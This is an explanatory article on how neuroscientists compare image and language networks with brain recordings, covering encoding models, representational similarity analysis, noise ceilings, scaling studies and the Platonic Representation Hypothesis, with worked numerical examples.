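# Similarity between brains and artificial neural networks trained on human data

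## What is being compared, and why the two might be alike

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, a design loosely based on the nervous system. Some of these networks recognise objects in photographs. Others, called language models, learn from very large amounts of human writing and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since about 2014, neuroscientists have compared activity in these networks with activity recorded from brains, and have often found that the network activity predicts the brain activity better than older models did. Some researchers conclude that the networks have come to work like brains. A few go further and expect a system that learned from human writing to have a human-like mind or personality. How far the evidence supports these conclusions depends on what was compared and on what "alike" means.

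### Artificial networks and brains

An artificial unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With that function, a unit with inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.3 outputs 0.7. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the pixels or words, each layer feeds the next, and the last produces the answer. The pattern of activity that a picture or sentence produces across a set of units is the network's *representation* of it. Neuroscientists use the same word for a pattern of activity across a set of neurons.

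The weights start out random. To train them, the program computes an answer for one example and compares it with the right answer. Backpropagation then works from the last layer back to the first, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. For most language models, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training repeats these small corrections an enormous number of times.

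A brain cell also combines many inputs through connections of varying strength, called synapses, and the brain learns by changing those strengths. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of network designs, describes how much else the artificial unit leaves out. A living neuron has a voltage that builds up and leaks away over time. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse, and resets. The dendrites, the branching fibres that collect the neuron's inputs, also do some processing of their own. The single number that an artificial unit sends on is best read as a firing rate, which omits the timing of individual spikes.

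Brains and artificial networks also differ in their wiring. In the simplest artificial networks, signals run one way, from layer to layer. Cortex has connections in both directions, and Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) note in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* that areas in macaque visual cortex project to others that are not their neighbours in the hierarchy.

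Brains and artificial networks are hardest to reconcile in how they learn. Backpropagation needs error signals to travel back through every layer along pathways that mirror the forward ones, which is why it is considered biologically implausible, according to *Local processors*, a review of computation in dendrites. The only signals available to a synapse are the activity of the two cells it joins and any teaching signal that reaches it. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* says that how the brain determines which synapses to change "remains unknown". Max and colleagues nonetheless argue that cortex uses some form of backpropagation. They point to neurons, found in several species, that respond to a mismatch between what an animal expected and what it got. They also built a simulated cortex that approximates backpropagation using separate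 error cells and purely local learning rules. The simulation makes it more credible that cortex could learn this way, but the experiments they propose are needed to test whether it does.

A person also has a body and learns words while seeing, handling and wanting things, whereas a model trained only on text has no body and none of these experiences. People learn from far less language, too. A child who hears 15,000 words a day hears about 55 million in ten years, while the training text of a large language model contains trillions.

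### Recurrent networks, transformers and "dynamics"

Many of the comparisons depend on how a network handles input that arrives over time, and two designs matter here. One is the *recurrent network*, which carries a state forward from one moment to the next. The new state depends on the old state h(t) and the current input x(t) through a rule F that stays the same at every step, written h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)). When such a network reads "the dog that chased the cats was tired" word by word, the only information it has about "dog" when it reaches "was" is what the state has preserved. A network's *learned dynamics* are this rule as shaped by training or experience. Brains are recurrent in the same broad sense, since their current activity depends on their activity a moment ago.

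A *transformer*, the design behind most current large language models, does not squeeze the past into one running state. It works from all the earlier words at once. A mechanism called attention calculates, for each word, how much to draw from each of the others, and every layer adds an update to the result of the layer before. "Dynamics" is then ambiguous, and Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, separates three meanings:

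- *Across layers.* The text and the weights stay fixed while the representation changes from one layer to the next: x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ)), where ℓ is the number of the layer and f differs from layer to layer.
- *Across generated words.* The model picks a word, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack of layers again on the longer text. The weights do not move.
- *Across training.* The weights themselves change, one small correction at a time.

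The analogy with a physical system evolving in time is loose in places, as Farid concedes. A pass through the layers takes only 6 to about 100 steps, and each step has its own weights, so no single rule repeats as F does in a recurrent network. During generation, the state is the entire text so far, which only grows and can never return to an earlier condition. Training corresponds most naturally to a lifetime's learning, not to anything that happens while a person listens to a sentence. Because these three senses differ, it helps to check which one an author means. *Neural Functional Alignment Space* (2026), for instance, uses the sense "across layers", treating a network's depth as an ordered trajectory and comparing that with the brain.

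### Recording a brain, and the noise ceiling

No instrument records every neuron in a human brain, so each comparison leaves out whatever its recordings miss. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, review the methods used for language, three of which matter most here.

| Method | What it picks up | Detail in space | Detail in time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
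| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | Millimetres | Seconds | Indirect and slow |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head | Under a centimetre at best | Milliseconds | Largely misses deep structures and the crowns of the cortical folds |
| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | Voltage from electrodes laid on the cortex | Millimetres | Under a millisecond | Only surgical patients, and only where the surgeon placed electrodes |

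fMRI is seriously limited for studying language because it is slow. The blood response peaks about six to eight seconds after the neural activity that causes it, and by then a person speaking at the usual two or three words a second has said another dozen or more. Even ECoG picks up the summed activity of many cells. Only microelectrodes record single spikes, and such recordings are rare in people.

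Researchers commonly compare a network with such data using an *encoding model*, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from the network's activity for the same stimuli. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) gave language models the sentences that people had read or heard in the scanner. They used part of the data to fit each recording site's response as a weighted sum of the activity of the model's units. They then predicted the responses to the remaining sentences and correlated these predictions with the measured responses.

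The resulting correlations look small, partly because the recordings are noisy. The same person reading the same sentence twice produces two different recordings, and no model of the sentence can predict the difference. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could reach given this noise, and the *brain score* is the raw correlation divided by the ceiling. In one of the datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used, the ceiling was 0.32, so a raw correlation of 0.16 gives a brain score of 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50. In another, the ceiling was 0.17, so the same raw correlation would give a brain score of 0.94. Explained variance scales with the square of the correlation, so a brain score of 0.50 means that the model accounts for a quarter of the explainable variance, not half.

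Since nobody can observe the noise-free signal, researchers have to estimate the ceiling from repeated recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, work through the mathematics. In the simplest case, where every repetition contains the same signal plus fresh noise, the ceiling for an average of n repetitions is

√( signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n) ).

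If the noise variance is nine times the signal variance, a single presentation has a ceiling of √(1/10), about 0.32, and averaging nine presentations raises it to √(1/2), about 0.71. Maier and colleagues show that when the repetitions come from different people, whose brains express the same signal differently, the usual estimators treat some real signal as noise and set the ceiling too low. The normalised score is the raw score divided by the ceiling, so a low ceiling inflates it. They suspect that this is why published scores often exceed ceilings estimated by the extrapolation method from the 2021 language study (Schrimpf is an author of both papers). When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they advise reporting a range from the raw score to the normalised one, which would be 0.16 to 0.50 in the example above. Their own tests used pictures and a television episode, so the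 size of the problem in language data is still unknown.

### Four ways of being alike

A network that scores well may resemble the brain in its behaviour, the geometry of its representations, its dynamics or its mechanism. It can resemble the brain in one of these ways without resembling it in the next.

*Same behaviour* means the same outputs for the same inputs. Two thermostats can both switch the heating on at 19 degrees, one because a strip of two metals bends as it cools, and the other because a chip reads a sensor and compares two numbers. Measuring the room's temperature would not distinguish them, but removing the second one's battery would, because it would stop working.

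Two systems have the *same geometry* if they treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike or different. For example, if "dog" and "wolf" produce similar patterns in one, they do so in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares systems in this way. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved for a simple class of networks that the same behaviour can arise from different geometries. In a network with one hidden layer whose units only add and multiply, doubling all the weights into one hidden unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. But that unit then counts for twice as much in the distance between any two stimuli. More elaborate changes of this kind allow almost any geometry. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network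 still placed every item correctly in its hierarchy. The same representations can also support different functions.

This freedom has a limit. Networks that must keep working when their weights are randomly disturbed have to adopt a geometry determined by the task, but coping with noisy inputs does not require this. Two systems with the same geometry may therefore share a need for robustness as well as a task. The proofs cover two-layer linear networks, and the same researchers found the pattern in simulations of nonlinear ones.

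Measures of representation can also disagree. An encoding model can reweight a network's units to best fit the brain data, which RSA in its basic form does not do. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that flexible linear prediction was worse at telling differently built models apart than measures that preserve geometry or the tuning of individual units. Quite different networks can therefore have high brain scores.

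*Same dynamics* means that activity moves forward in time by the same rule. Imagine two networks that must remember where a light flashed. In both, eight positions of the light produce eight patterns arranged in a ring, and RSA applied just after the flash finds no difference between them. Afterwards the activity in one network stays put, while in the other it slides slowly round the ring. (The answers can still agree, if the output stage corrects for the time elapsed.)

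*Same mechanism* is the most demanding, because it requires that corresponding parts do corresponding jobs and cause one another's changes in corresponding ways. Two systems can share dynamics without sharing a mechanism. A pendulum making small swings and a circuit made of a coil and a capacitor obey the same equation, even though the pendulum is a weight moving under gravity and the circuit works by moving charge. Evidence about mechanism usually requires interfering with the parts, as with the battery.

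Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction, due to the neuroscientist David Marr, between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical material that carries out the procedure. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses this distinction to caution against inferring a system's procedure from its behaviour. Psychologists had long taken certain human abilities as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols by rules. Neural networks now show similar behaviour, and the essay argues that this undermines much of that evidence. The same caution applies to inferring a brain-like procedure from a network's human-like answers.

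### Three reasons to expect similarity

The first reason the two might be alike is that they have similar architectures. Brains and artificial networks both consist of many simple elements that compute together and learn by adjusting their connections. Schrimpf and colleagues describe the machinery of such networks as "abstractly similar to biological neurons". Image-recognition networks also pass their input through a series of stages, much like the visual cortex. On this view, systems that are built in similar ways and face similar tasks will tend to arrive at similar solutions.

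The second reason the two might be alike is that the networks are trained on human data. Text reflects what people notice, how they group things and what they are likely to say next. A network that becomes very good at predicting text has to capture those regularities, and one way would be to organise information as the writers do. Some proponents extend the argument from how people represent words to how they choose and feel, and conclude that the networks have human-like minds.

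The third reason is that brains and networks learn about the same world, in which objects persist, animals fall into kinds and some events regularly follow others. If there are only a few good ways to capture that structure, any capable learner should end up close to one of them, whatever it is made of and even if its data didn't come from humans. The strongest version of this idea is that large networks are converging on a single model of the world.

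## Image-recognition networks and the visual cortex

Researchers first compared modern networks with brains in vision, where their structures look most alike. Signals from the eyes enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1), whose neurons respond to local features such as an edge at a particular angle. The signals then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), whose neurons respond to more complex shapes and to whole objects. Neuroscientists call this route the ventral visual stream, and the layers of an image-recognition network resemble its stages.

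In 2014, two groups reported that the networks resembled the visual cortex in how they responded to images, as well as in their architecture. Yamins and colleagues found that networks built to name objects well could predict the responses of neurons in the higher visual cortex of monkeys. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found that a deep network came close to matching how the inferior temporal cortex of humans and monkeys groups images. These results attracted much attention because the networks had learned from labelled pictures, not from brain recordings. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025) reports that networks of this kind are still the most accurate models of responses in the ventral stream.

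### Comparing distances and predicting responses

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used RSA. The researcher shows the same images to the network and to the brain and, within each system, measures how different the activity patterns are for every pair of images. The usual distance is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, so identical patterns are at distance 0 and unrelated ones at about 1. Four images make six pairs. Here are some invented distances:

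| Pair | Network | Brain | Rank in network | Rank in brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5 | 4 |
| Dog and truck | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Wolf and car | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Wolf and truck | 1.0 | 0.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Car and truck | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation compares the two columns of ranks. Four of the six pairs differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) = 0.89. In both systems, the two animals are close together, as are the two vehicles, and the animals are far from the vehicles. The comparison uses only distances, so it doesn't require matching units to neurons. Real studies use far more images. A set of 720, for example, makes 258,840 pairs.

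Yamins and colleagues instead predicted the recordings themselves, with an encoding model. Let X be a table with a row for each image and a column for each network unit, and Y a table with the same rows and a column for each recording site. Ridge regression, a common choice, finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without a penalty, a network with thousands of units could fit the responses to a few hundred images perfectly but predict responses to new images badly. Researchers therefore compute the score on held-out images, and how they divide the images matters, as later work on language showed.

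A linear map of this kind can stretch, shrink, mix or discard units. Suppose 5 of a network's 1,000 units track the brightness of a picture, and a patch of cortex responds only to brightness. Ridge regression can put almost all the weight on those five units, and the network will score well even though the other 995 have nothing to do with the patch. RSA on all 1,000 units would probably find a poor match. But a linear map cannot build a nonlinear combination of features that the units lack. If a neuron fires when an object is red or round but not both, no weighted sum of a "red" unit and a "round" unit will reproduce its responses. A high score from an encoding model therefore means that the network contains information that predicts the brain's responses, in a form that a linear map can extract. It doesn't show what else the network contains or whether the brain arranges the information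 in the same way.

### What an untrained network already shares

A network has a structure before training. Many image-recognition networks are convolutional, which means that each early unit receives input from a small patch of the picture and the same filter applies at every position. Neurons in V1 also respond to small patches of the visual field. Researchers can test a network with random weights to see how much of its similarity to the brain comes from its structure.

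Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks from scratch, varying the design, the size and the number of training images while keeping the rest of the procedure largely the same. They then used the networks to predict recordings from 102 neurons in V1, 103 neurons in V2, 88 electrode sites in V4 and 168 electrode sites in IT, all in monkeys. They also checked whether each network confused the same objects that primates confuse.

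Some of the untrained networks had brain scores above zero. The fully convolutional networks started highest. Vision transformers, which apply attention to pieces of the picture and build in fewer assumptions about images, started lower and needed more training data to catch up. With enough training, the different designs reached about the same brain score, which suggests that architecture mostly affects how much data a network needs to reach it. But every network started with a behavioural score of almost zero. So random filters can produce part of the similarity to neural recordings, but the human-like or monkey-like pattern of mistakes appears only with training.

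Some studies have found that untrained networks match or beat trained ones as models of early visual cortex. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare a small convolutional network with fMRI responses to 720 pictures. At V1, the untrained network scored 0.053, and the same network trained by backpropagation scored 0.022. In an object-selective area further along the visual stream, the trained network scored higher, at 0.008 versus −0.003. A companion paper, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026), reported that backpropagation removed about 90% of the network's similarity to V1 in a single pass through the training images. Two learning rules that use only local signals seemed to preserve much more of it.

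These were small studies by one independent researcher, using brain scans of three people and a network trained on 8,000 tiny images. The correlations are also very low. Each picture's brightness, a single number, had a correlation of 0.054 at V1, as high as the untrained network's. Leutenegger has since published corrections that undo most of the original conclusions.

One correction fixed a programming error in the networks trained with the two local rules. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity, using the current batch of images during training and stored averages afterwards. In these networks it had stayed in training mode during the test, which cancelled the drift in activity that the study was measuring. In Leutenegger's corrected analysis, the finding reversed for one of the rules, predictive coding, which lost more similarity than backpropagation (0.040 against 0.031).

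The untrained network's advantage also depended on the size of the test images. The trained network had learned from images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison with the brain used images 224 pixels wide. With 32-pixel test images, the advantage disappeared (the untrained network scored 0.045 and the trained one 0.046).

The most general correction concerns how researchers prepare the data for RSA. Some voxels, the small blocks of tissue that fMRI measures, respond strongly to nearly every picture, and others respond weakly. Unless the researcher subtracts these averages, all the activity patterns share a common profile. The distance between two pictures then depends largely on how strongly each drives the area as a whole, which in V1 follows the picture's contrast, and much less on finer differences between the patterns. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*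 (Leutenegger, 2026) traced the untrained advantage to this profile. Removing the profile reduced the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset with eight people, the advantage appeared when the profile was left in, but none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network under that dataset's standard preparation.

Of the same 28 analyses run on the original data, five favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the trained one, and fourteen did not clearly favour either. Ridge regression put the trained network ahead in both datasets. But a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks did. Leutenegger set out 88 predictions in advance and reports that 24 failed. Nobody else has yet repeated the work. For now, it is better evidence of how fragile RSA rankings can be than of whether learning makes a network's early layers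 more or less like V1.

### Better recognition without better prediction

The 2014 results encouraged a simple expectation: as networks got better at recognising objects, they would also become better models of the visual cortex. For some years that held. Gokce and Schrimpf's 600 networks show where it stops. They fitted a curve to the scores as a function of C, the total computation spent on training in units of 10¹³ operations:

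- brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)
- behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

On these curves, going from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations raises the brain score from about 0.35 to 0.42 and the behavioural score from 0.19 to 0.39. Another hundredfold increase would add only about 0.03 to the brain score but 0.15 to the behavioural score. The brain score levels off at 0.48, about half of the best possible, however much computation is used. Extra training raises the score most for IT and least for V1. Networks trained without labels showed the same plateau, as did 94 ready-made networks, some of which had learned from much larger collections of pictures. These projections are extrapolated from the networks tested, and Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond that range. They suggest that different architectures, or training partly on brain recordings, might raise the score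 past this plateau.

Linsley and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argued in 2023 that networks optimised for performance were becoming worse models of IT, and they titled a 2025 article *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. A decline would mean that the most accurate networks recognise objects in ways the brain does not. A plateau could instead mean that networks have learned the part of the brain's solution that object recognition requires, and that the rest depends on something else. Gokce and Schrimpf's formula can level off but cannot turn downwards, so their fitted curves cannot be used to tell a plateau from a decline.

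In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues object to inferring similarity from prediction scores. Pictures of different objects also differ in texture, colour and contrast. A network that responds to texture may predict the activity of a brain area that responds to shape, because texture and shape are correlated in photographs. Distinguishing the two requires varying one while keeping the other fixed, which benchmarks built on ordinary photographs rarely do. Leutenegger's brightness-and-contrast baseline illustrates this concern in V1, but it is weaker evidence about IT, where such simple features should explain less.

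### Comparing patterns across many brain regions

Another difficulty is that very different networks get nearly the same score. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 networks on fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. The networks had been trained on still images or video, for purposes such as naming objects, matching pictures with captions and reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learn by predicting missing parts of videos, did best overall. But in most of the 19 brain regions, several other networks were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, even though they differed from it in design, training data and purpose.

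Höfling and colleagues also measured how well one person's brain predicts another's. A network that matched a brain region as well as another person's brain does would pass what Feather and colleagues call the NeuroAI Turing Test. The best networks met or exceeded this standard in almost every region with ridge regression, but fell short with RSA. The leading V-JEPA 2 model's RSA score, for instance, ranged from 86% of the brain-to-brain score in V6, a region of the dorsal stream, down to 30% in the fusiform face complex.

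One person's V1 is most similar to another person's V1, slightly less similar to their V2, and much less similar to distant regions. Each region has such a profile, a list of its similarities to all 19 regions in another person's brain. Under the new test, a network layer that really resembles V1 should have V1's profile as well as a high score for V1. The researchers compute the layer's similarity to each region and correlate that list with V1's profile.

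Comparing similarities across several regions can distinguish layers that match one region equally well. In an invented example, V1 in one brain has similarities of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 to V1, V2, V4 and IT in another. Layer A's similarities to those regions are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and layer B's are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The two layers tie at 0.5 on V1, but A's four similarities correlate perfectly with the brain's, while B's have a correlation of −0.73. Layer B may contain a rich mixture of features that can predict almost any visual region, which would make it a poor model of V1 even though it is useful for predicting V1.

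In the recordings, the profiles were very similar from person to person and differed between regions. They also had some basis in anatomy. Höfling and colleagues compared them with a map of nerve-fibre connections averaged over 1,065 people and found above-chance agreement for six regions, including V1, V2 and V3. Every network fell short of the brain-to-brain standard on the profiles. The networks with the highest ordinary scores often did not have the most brain-like profiles, and V-JEPA 2 did poorly in most regions. For most regions, few networks were among the best on both criteria.

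This is stronger evidence against a close match than a low score would be, because the networks fail a test that individual brains pass easily. But it comes from only ten people and one dataset. Brains also share properties that no network could be expected to have, such as a blood supply that shapes the fMRI signal. If these properties affect the profiles, they would make brains look more alike than their computations are. The partial agreement with the fibre map makes it less likely that measurement explains everything, but measurement could still contribute.

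Höfling and colleagues suggest why similarity rose with accuracy at first and then stopped rising. Natural images have strong regularities, such as edges, textures and smooth surfaces, and any system that learns to see will acquire general-purpose features that capture them. Brains and networks would then share those features but use them differently to recognise objects. On this account, a middling similarity score reflects the shared visual world more than a shared method. They recommend distinguishing the claim that a network is a good tool for predicting a brain region's activity from the claim that it is a model of how the region computes. Model-recovery tests, in which researchers already know the right answer and check whether they can recover it with the measure, would show how far a score can support the second claim.

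### Looking for backpropagated signals in the brain

All of these comparisons use a network's forward activity, the signals that pass from the image to the output. Backpropagation also sends error signals, called gradients, in the opposite direction. A layer's gradient is how much a small change in its activity would change the error. If the visual cortex learned by something like backpropagation, signals resembling these gradients might appear in brain recordings.

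In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for gradients in brain responses to images. They used DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels, and derived three predictions from a proposal that the brain carries gradients in activity that runs from higher areas to lower ones. Gradients should predict brain responses, and they should do so later than forward activity does, since the brain needs an error before it can send one back. They should also appear first in the higher areas, which correspond to the network's deep layers (those nearest the output), and then in the lower ones.

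The researchers computed the gradients for each picture, compressed them, and used ridge regression to predict existing fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four. To check whether the gradients added information beyond the forward activity, they compared a model that used both with one that used the same number of features from forward activity alone.

The first prediction held. Gradients predicted responses in both kinds of recording and explained some of the responses that forward activity did not, mostly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the picture appeared. Seven other networks gave similar results. But the gradients did not follow the order that backpropagation requires. As in earlier studies, forward activity in shallow layers (those nearest the input) matched areas near V1 and predicted responses best at earlier times, while activity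 in deep layers matched areas further away and peaked later. Backpropagation would require the gradients to peak one after another, after the last layer of the forward pass, but the gradients of all the layers peaked at the same time as that layer. Gradients from deep layers best matched areas near V1, and gradients from shallow layers best matched higher areas, which is the reverse of the expected spatial order. That reversed correlation was weak (−0.27), so the evidence that the expected order was absent is stronger than the evidence that it was reversed.

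Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks may share much of the content of their representations but learn them by different mechanisms. The experiment fairly tests for a backward sweep through the visual hierarchy. The same recordings revealed the order of the forward layers, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why they showed no backward order. The result is weaker evidence about other ways of approximating backpropagation, such as the cortical error neurons proposed by Max and colleagues, which need not produce such a sweep in MEG. The participants were only looking at pictures, some of them while doing a memory task. They were not being trained to see better, so the signals that change synapses in the visual cortex may have been faint or absent.

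## The claim that all large networks converge on one representation

The general-purpose features that Höfling and colleagues describe may explain why very different image networks predict activity in the visual cortex about equally well. A bolder explanation is that capable networks are all approaching a single representation of the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing the scene are like two of these shadows. On this view, a network that learned enough from photographs and another that learned enough from sentences would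 learn the same underlying structure.

The claim concerns the geometry of the representations, so two networks could satisfy it with entirely different weights and units.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because every additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to distinguish cats from dogs could rely on the shape of the ears, but fewer representations would work for one that also has to describe scenes and judge distances. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And they tend towards simple solutions, so two of them are less likely to solve the same problem in different and needlessly complicated ways.

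They add a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Consider a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Its best strategy is to make the similarity of observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If sand and sea each appear in 1% of scenes, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is 3.9. Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that neither loses any information. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and sentences, so networks that learn from either will learn the same similarities.

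Real pictures and sentences don't meet that condition. A short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph can express "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. They therefore expect representations to agree only to the extent that the two inputs share information, and they found that longer captions brought language models closer to image networks. They also note that developers often try to imitate human performance, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

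### Neighbours and distances

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then measured *nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each picture, they found the k other pictures that the image network represented most similarly, and the k other captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. The overlap is the share of pictures in the first list whose captions are in the second. If k is 5 and two pictures match, the overlap is 0.4. The final score is the average over all the pictures.

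With k set to 10, language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with the image networks. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most differences unexplained.

The other measure in the dispute is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which uses the similarities between all pairs of items. Let K be a table whose entry K(i, j) is the dot product of one system's representations of items i and j, and let L be the same table for the other system. Centring subtracts the row and column averages (and adds back the overall average), giving K̄ and L̄. Then

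CKA = Σ K̄(i, j) L̄(i, j) / √( Σ K̄(i, j)² × Σ L̄(i, j)² ),

where the sums run over every i and j. The result lies between 0 and 1. CKA is a close relative of RSA, but it depends on the sizes of the similarities, while RSA with a Spearman correlation depends only on their order.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that two systems each represent six objects by a single number:

| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
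|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| System B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every object has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, so the overlap with k = 1 is perfect. CKA is only 0.25, because in A the animals are closer to the vehicles than to the fruit, and in B they are closer to the fruit.

Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They preferred comparing nearest neighbours, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the evidence narrower than the claim. Their idealised networks agree on all similarities, while their main experiment tested only whether networks agree on which items are close.

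### More than 600 networks and four brains

Huh and colleagues extended the hypothesis to brains in one short section, reasoning that brains and networks learn about the same world. If this is right, more capable networks should be more like the brain.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on 594 image networks and 36 language models. The brain data were fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. The image networks received the same photographs, and the language models received written captions of them. The researchers computed CKA between each network and each of 180 brain regions. A network's score was its average CKA over the best-matching 5% of regions, measured about three quarters of the way through its layers.

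More capable networks tended to be more similar to the brain. The correlation between brain similarity and performance was 0.89 for the language models, on a combined set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and 0.53 for the image networks, on naming objects. Shen and colleagues also followed some networks through training. In the language models, brain similarity levelled off after about 10% of the training text, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability.

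The correlations show that more capable networks tend to be more similar to the brain. They don't show that any network is close to the brain, since a correlation of 0.89 could arise even if similarity rose only from 0.10 to 0.12. The evidence for a stepping stone is weaker still, because a network can learn one thing before another without the second depending on the first. Because the four people were looking at pictures, the language-model result is about the content of scenes more than about how brains process language.

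Other work fits the idea that brains and networks are converging on a common representation. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that image networks closer to human fMRI responses are also closer to one another. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes a similar finding. However, shared general-purpose features would produce the same pattern.

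For language, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that they broadly support the hypothesis. But one of those studies, by Lin and colleagues, found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed when trained models were compared with untrained ones of the same size and design. This comparison helps control for the fact that larger models usually have more units, which give an encoding model more features to fit with.

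### How size inflates the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size can also distort comparisons between networks. A wider network, with more units in each layer, can get a higher CKA score without being more similar to the other system. Random patterns in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each item is similar to itself and hardly anything else. CKA includes each item's similarity to itself, so even two unrelated networks match on those entries. If two networks have independent random features, with d units each, their expected score on n items is roughly d / (d + n). With 1,024 items, that is about 0.16 for 192 units and 0.89 for 8,192. Units in real networks are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but it still grows with width. Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids the problem, because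 its chance level is k / (n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours compared.

Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Networks with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, while networks with 24 and 80 layers give 1,920. When scores vary only by chance, the highest of 1,920 will usually exceed the highest of 288. Gröger and colleagues simulated networks with no real relationship to each other and found that the highest CKA score rose steadily with the number of layers.

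Their remedy is to measure what chance would produce for each pair of networks:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the maximum.
2. Shuffle which caption goes with which picture, using the same shuffle in all layers, and find the maximum again. Any real correspondence is now gone, but the widths and depths have not changed.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times (200 in their simulations) to get a *null distribution*, the range of scores to expect by chance.
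4. Set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and the real score taken together.
5. Calculate (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), and count negative results as zero.

Suppose that two small networks have a similarity score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.15, and two large ones have a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The increase in the raw score suggests strong convergence, but the calibrated scores are nearly equal, at 0.18 for the small pair and 0.17 for the large pair.

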